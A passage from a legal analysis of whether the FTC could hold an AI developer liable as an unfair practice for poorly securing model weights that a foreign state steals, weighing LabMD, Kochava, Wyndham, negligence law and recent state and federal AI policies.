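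The argument from publication is much stronger for an ordinary model. In 2023 one of Meta's language models leaked online, and within months the company released a more capable successor for anyone to download. It would have been odd for the FTC to treat the leak as a serious injury to the public while its staff praised similar releases. If a stolen model is only slightly better than those already available, the government has in effect accepted most of the fraud the stolen model makes possible. The one-sixth correction applies the same idea in dollars.

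If the FTC punished developers for losing their weights but never for publishing them, a company with poor security could also avoid liability by publishing. Developers that depend on subscriptions would rarely do that, because they would be giving away their main product. But a company with few customers and high security costs might be tempted to, and publication would expose the public to the danger that the FTC's case was meant to prevent.

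## How far national-security policy can support an unfairness claim

The strategic loss is not part of the FTC's case, although it may be the harm that worries officials in Washington most. DiResta notes that a January 2025 executive order made American "dominance" in AI official policy, partly for national security. The FTC might cite such policies to strengthen a weak case. Section 5(n) lets it treat "established public policies" as evidence, but not as a "primary basis" for calling a practice unfair.

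### What a policy can prove

The public-policy clause doesn't add to the kinds of injury that count. If Congress passed a law declaring that the theft of model weights endangers the nation, the FTC could cite it to show that the theft is serious, but would still have to find injury to consumers.

The FTC wrote in its 1980 statement that policies matter more when objective evidence of injury is hard to obtain. National-security policy could therefore help more with a claim about a mass-casualty attack using stolen weights, since there is no record of one. But if the FTC had little evidence beyond the policy, a judge could conclude that the policy had become the primary basis for the unfairness finding.

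When the FTC relies heavily on a policy, the 1980 statement requires that policy to be widely accepted and set out in formal sources, which excludes "the isolated decision of a single state or a single court". The FTC added that a policy can settle the question of injury only if it is suitable for the FTC to enforce.

Two examples in the statement show the kind of policy the agency had in mind. A mail-order firm had sued customers in courts that were unreasonably hard for them to reach, which the FTC found unfair by analogy with the constitutional right to due process. Car makers and their distributors had repossessed customers' cars, resold them and kept the surplus, and the FTC required refunds under the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that nearly every state has adopted. Both policies concerned how to treat a person on the other side of a dispute, whereas most national-security policy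 concerns how to treat foreign governments and seldom specifies what a company owes to individual members of the public.

### Footnote 24 of *LabMD*

Under the 1980 statement, the FTC could act without an established policy if it had convincing independent evidence of unjustified injury. That might not be enough in the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Alabama, Florida and Georgia. In footnote 24 of the 2018 *LabMD* opinion, Judge Tjoflat called the public-policy clause "ambiguous" and declined to read it as letting the FTC sue solely because consumers had suffered substantial injury. Under his reading, the practice must also be unfair under a "well-established legal standard" that comes from a statute, the Constitution or the common law.

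On this view, the FTC could prove that a developer's weak security benefited no one and caused $500 million of fraud that victims could not avoid, and still lose because no established law condemned weak security.

Tjoflat required a clear and well-established policy in every unfairness case. He took this requirement from the FTC's 1980 statement, which applies it only "to the extent that" the agency relies heavily on policy. The same statement says that consumer injury can be enough by itself.

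The footnote also fits the statute badly, because Congress wrote that the FTC "may" consider established policies, while the footnote requires it to find one in every case. The conflict is only partial, since a legal standard could be necessary in every case without being the primary basis for any. But Manne, Hurwitz and Stout (2018), in *For LabMD, the Devil Is in the Not-So-Well Specified Details*, point out that Congress created the FTC largely to deal with conduct that other laws don't forbid. They also find the footnote hard to reconcile with a later part of the opinion, where Tjoflat accepts that the FTC can establish new unfair practices one case at a time.

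Critics of the FTC disagreed about whether to welcome the ruling. Manne and colleagues report that Berin Szóka saw it as an overdue rebuke to an agency that had stretched its power. Neil Chilson worried that it weakened Congress's command not to base cases on public policy, because it leads the FTC to look for policies again.

The footnote may not bind later courts. Tjoflat threw out the FTC's order for vagueness, so the result didn't depend on what he wrote about unfairness. Lawyers call such remarks dicta. In the Federalist Society's *Courthouse Steps LabMD Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2018), a recorded discussion, Chilson described the passage as "possibly dicta". Scott Delacourt, a lawyer on the same call, guessed that the judges had disagreed about the harder questions and settled on a narrow answer, though he admitted this was speculation.

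### Courts that read the statute differently

Kochava, the location-data company, asked Judge Winmill to apply Tjoflat's requirement, and he refused. In the District of Idaho's *Federal Trade Commission v. Kochava Inc* (May 2023), he relied partly on Ninth Circuit rulings such as *Neovi*, which list only the three conditions about injury. He also found that Section 5 does not mention a breach of other law, although Congress could easily have included that requirement. He reached the same conclusion in *Federal Trade Commission v. Kochava, Inc* (2025), and held that *Loper Bright* changed nothing because he had never deferred to the FTC's reading.

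No appeals court reviewed Winmill's rulings. The Yale Journal on Regulation reports that the case ended in a settlement after nearly four years.

In *Wyndham*, the Third Circuit left open whether meeting the three conditions is enough to make a practice unfair. The FTC may not call a practice unfair "unless" it meets them, and Judge Ambro observed that this wording makes the conditions necessary but not necessarily sufficient. "Unfair" could therefore arguably require something more.

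Wyndham suggested several additions to the unfairness test, including that conduct must be unethical or unscrupulous, which Ambro rejected. Wyndham also offered a dictionary definition of unfair conduct as "not equitable", and Ambro replied that the company would fail that test anyway because it had broken its privacy promise. A developer that has promised strangers nothing would be in a better position, but the FTC could answer that saving money by leaving strangers exposed to a danger the company knows about is hardly equitable. An extra condition of this kind would concern fairness in the ordinary sense, so the FTC could meet it more easily than it could meet footnote 24.

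The disagreement makes the choice of court matter to both sides. If the FTC sued in a federal court in California, where several leading developers are headquartered, Ninth Circuit law would apply. If it used its own administrative process, as it did against LabMD, the developer could appeal to any circuit in which it does business, and a company with customers in Atlanta would presumably choose the Eleventh Circuit.

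### Whether negligence law protects strangers

Judge Tjoflat traced the case against LabMD to negligence law, which makes people pay for harm they carelessly cause, and the FTC could try relying on negligence law against an AI developer too. *The Eleventh Circuit Limits the FTC’s Authority to Challenge Practices as “Unfair”* (Royall, Cunningham and Rawicki, 2018) warns that this approach would let companies use the defences developed in negligence cases, including arguments about proximate cause.

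Under the summary Tjoflat quoted, a negligence claim requires harm to an interest that the law protects against accidental harm. The defendant must have been careless towards the victim or a group that includes the victim, and that carelessness must be a legal cause of the harm. Victims can lose the right to sue through their own conduct, though that would rarely matter here.

Negligence law protects people's bodies more firmly than their money, so the 10,000 deaths would count as harm to a protected interest. The fraud losses might not, because courts usually don't let strangers recover purely financial losses. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), a long gas leak drove thousands of people out of a Los Angeles neighbourhood, and local businesses sued over the customers they lost. The California Supreme Court rejected their claims because the leak had not injured them or damaged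 their property.

State courts also disagree about carelessness with data. Pennsylvania's highest court held in 2018 that an employer had to take reasonable care of the employee records it kept on internet-connected computers. A year later, Georgia's highest court found no general duty of that kind in a case about a state agency that had mistakenly emailed out thousands of people's details. A rule that states disagree on is hard to call "well-established". Both cases also concerned records about the people who sued.

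Cases about stolen weapons may be a closer comparison. In *Estate of Strever v. Cline* (1996), boys took a pistol from an unlocked pickup truck and one of them shot another. The Montana Supreme Court held that the gun's owner owed the general public a duty to store it safely, which could help the FTC. But the court also held that he wasn't liable, because the theft and the reckless handling of the gun had broken the chain of causation, and a developer could cite that holding in its defense. The ruling also reflects only one state's view.

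Negligence law would not help a claim based on the strategic loss. It would also be a poor fit for a lawsuit filed before any theft, because a negligence claim normally requires that someone has already suffered harm.

Footnote 24 would therefore create a mismatch, because the fraud losses are the harm most likely to succeed under the text of Section 5(n), while the deaths fit best under negligence law. The FTC could argue that leaving the weakness open was careless because it endangered lives, and then rely on the fraud to show consumer injury. A strict judge would reply that the carelessness and the injury must concern the same interest.

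### Which policies would count

If negligence law isn't enough, the FTC could look for a policy about the theft itself. The most firmly established are federal criminal laws. The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 makes it a crime to steal a trade secret to benefit a foreign government, and older laws punish hacking. These are formal national policies against what the foreign state does in the example, so they are good evidence that the theft is harmful.

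These laws are much weaker evidence that the developer did anything wrong, because Congress aimed them at the thief. Trade-secret law does expect an owner to take reasonable measures to keep the information secret, but an owner that fails to do so loses the law's protection rather than becoming liable to the public.

The federal government came closer to regulating weights directly in January 2025, when the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring a licence to export the unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, with exceptions for companies based in the United States and close allies. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. No replacement covering model weights is publicly known.

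A withdrawn rule is poor evidence of established policy. The withdrawal may also help the developer, because the department complained of burdensome regulation, though it didn't claim that stolen weights were harmless. The rule would have been an imperfect fit anyway, because it mainly restricted companies from sending weights abroad, and a developer whose weights are stolen hasn't sent them.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, regulates the developer's own conduct. Large developers of frontier models must publish and follow a safety framework that covers, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised transfer. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation.

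But SB 53 doesn't set a minimum level of security, so a developer that published a modest framework and kept to it would comply. A theft of weights is a reportable "critical safety incident" only if it leads to death or bodily injury, so a company might not have to tell the state about a theft that killed or injured no one. The law's definition of catastrophic risk covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. The attack in the example is far above that threshold, but the fraud losses are below it because they total $500 million and are spread over many separate crimes.

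New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments brought it closer to California's law, so it too relies on published frameworks, and it requires large developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Two states have now adopted this policy, but that is not wide acceptance. A federal executive order of December 2025 also directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with national policy, which makes it harder to present state laws as a national consensus.

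The EU's AI Act directly requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to give them adequate cybersecurity protection. But the 1980 statement doesn't mention foreign law, and an American judge is unlikely to treat it as established US public policy.

Published federal advice could show that a developer knew what precautions to take, which matters for foreseeability, but no company breaks the law by ignoring it. In April 2024 the National Security Agency and its partners, in *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, recommended that organisations isolate the storage of model weights and harden the interfaces used to access them. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 directs defence, homeland-security and intelligence agencies to help developers protect their work from hackers and insiders. The joint warning of September 2026 is less useful here because it concerns distillation.

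President Trump signed the White House accord of 29 September 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The internal controls could include limits on who can access the weights, but that is at most an indirect promise about theft. The accord is also voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, so it isn't a formal source of law. It might be more useful in a deception case, if a company advertised its commitment to customers and didn't keep it.

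| Policy | Present state | What it requires on weights | Established public policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal espionage and hacking laws | In force | Nothing from the owner towards the public; they punish the thief | Yes, but only on the harm of theft |
| January 2025 export rule | Not enforced since May 2025 | A licence to send certain weights abroad | No |
| California's SB 53 | In force | A published security framework, which the developer must follow | Formal, but not widely shared |
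| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Also relies on a published framework | Formal, but not widely shared |
| Federal guidance and warnings | Current | Nothing binding; advice on isolating weights | No |
| White House accord | Signed September 2026 | Voluntary internal controls and outside audits | No |

The FTC could still cite the two state laws as evidence, though they would carry less weight than a national statute. They would be most useful against a developer that had broken its own published framework, because the FTC could then point to a duty the company had defined for itself. It is much more doubtful that a law less than a year old is "well-established" enough for footnote 24.

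### Whether the subject belongs to another agency

A developer could also argue that the FTC is the wrong agency. It could cite the 1980 statement, which warns that FTC action "might not be appropriate" on health and safety matters that belong to another agency. The statement also gives the FTC's refusal to make a rule on aerosol propellants as an example of a case where a policy was unsuited to FTC enforcement.

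The propellant case differs because other agencies had the power to act on fluorocarbons. In 1978 the Food and Drug Administration and the Environmental Protection Agency banned most aerosol products that contained them. No agency has comparable power over the security of a private company's weights. The FBI can investigate a theft, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency can give advice, and the Commerce Department can restrict exports. None of them has a general power to order a developer to close an old account that still has access to the weights, so the public may have no protection if the FTC does not act.

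But the lack of a regulator might be deliberate. The government dropped its rule on exporting weights and then chose a voluntary accord. A judge could reasonably see this as a decision to leave security to the companies for now, though Congress has not made that decision.

Neither passage limits the FTC's legal power. The agency was explaining how it would use its discretion, and "might not" is cautious wording. The Tenth Circuit rejected a similar jurisdictional objection in *Accusearch*. Agencies often have overlapping powers, and a company that has neglected an obvious weakness has no right to choose which agency brings a case.

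The objection is more persuasive as a point about the FTC's expertise. The agency has spent two decades judging whether companies use sensible passwords and monitor their networks. It has much less experience judging how likely a foreign intelligence service is to attack a particular laboratory or pass a stolen model to criminals, and much of the evidence on that would be classified. The FTC could rely on its own knowledge in a case about a neglected account, but a case about whether a developer had prepared for 1,000 state hackers would depend on information that other agencies may not be willing to disclose in court.

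The FTC's current leaders would probably be reluctant to bring such a claim anyway. DiResta describes a "dual approach", in which the agency has cut back cases about what AI products can do but still pursues companies that lie about them. In July 2026, the FTC proposed a policy statement on AI accuracy that also focuses on consumer deception.

### The major-questions doctrine

The developer could also raise the same objection under the major-questions doctrine, which requires clear authority from Congress for an agency's most significant decisions. The developer would cite the Texas ruling against the CFPB and argue that national AI security is at least as important as discrimination by financial companies.

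Judge Winmill of the District of Idaho rejected a similar argument in *Kochava*. He held that the doctrine didn't apply because the FTC hadn't issued a regulation and was "merely asking a court to interpret and apply a statute".

That reasoning would help the FTC most if it sued a developer in federal court, less if it issued its own administrative order, and hardly at all if it made a rule for the whole industry. Even in court, the reasoning is open to question, because the major questions doctrine concerns how to read a statute, and the statute means the same thing whether the agency makes a rule or files a lawsuit. A higher court might well treat a lawsuit with huge consequences as a major question too.

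The size of the claim would probably matter more than where the FTC made it. If the agency asked one company to spend $1 million closing an account it had known about for a year, the case would look much like the data-security cases the FTC has brought since 2005. If it asked every developer for a $100 million upgrade because the country was in a race with China, it would be setting national policy under a law that doesn't mention AI or foreign governments. Relying more heavily on national security to show that the case was important would also help the developer show that it raised a major question.

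### What the 2024 data law shows

Congress has given the FTC one law to enforce that is explicitly about foreign adversaries, the Protecting Americans' Data from Foreign Adversaries Act of 2024. Under the Act, companies that sell personal information they didn't collect directly from the people it describes (data brokers) may not make Americans' sensitive personal data available to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or to companies those countries control. Violating the Act counts as violating an FTC rule on unfair or deceptive practices, so the agency can seek civil penalties for a first offence.

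The Act wouldn't cover the theft in the example. Model weights aren't a file of personal data, and storing them doesn't make the developer a data broker. Even if a model had memorised some patients' records, the developer wouldn't be selling those records. The Act matters mainly for what it suggests about the FTC's role.

An advocate for the FTC would say that protecting weights is a natural extension of the national-security role Congress has already given the agency. The Act also treats transferring data to an adversary as wrongful in itself, without proof that any particular American lost money.

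The developer would draw the opposite conclusion from the Act. When Congress directed the FTC to keep data from foreign states, it specified which countries, companies and kinds of data were covered, and did not include model weights. If Section 5 already let the FTC police how companies handle anything a rival state might want, Congress would have had little need for the Act.

*Wyndham* weakens that last argument. The company pointed to three later laws on data security and said they would make no sense if the FTC already had general power over the subject. The Third Circuit disagreed, because each law did something new. Some required the FTC to make rules that had been optional, and one eased its burden of proving injury under Section 5(n). The 2024 Act also did something new, since the FTC no longer has to prove injury to consumers when a broker sells to an adversary.

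Ambro also distinguished the Supreme Court's ruling that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) couldn't regulate tobacco. The FDA had denied for decades that it had that power, while Congress passed six laws on the assumption that tobacco would stay on sale. The FTC has no comparable record of denying power over model weights, though it has never claimed that power either.

So the Act doesn't show that Congress either took weight security away from the FTC or gave it to the FTC. Its most significant feature may be that it removed the need to prove consumer injury, the condition the FTC has most trouble meeting after a theft of weights. Congress could do the same for AI developers in a few lines, but until it does, the FTC has to prove the injury.

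Enforcement so far offers little guidance. In February 2026 the FTC sent letters to 13 data brokers reminding them of the law. The letters said the FTC had found signs that the brokers offered information about who serves in the armed forces, and warned of penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. No court ruling under the Act is publicly known, so it is unclear how well the FTC could prove in court that a foreign adversary obtained something it shouldn't have.
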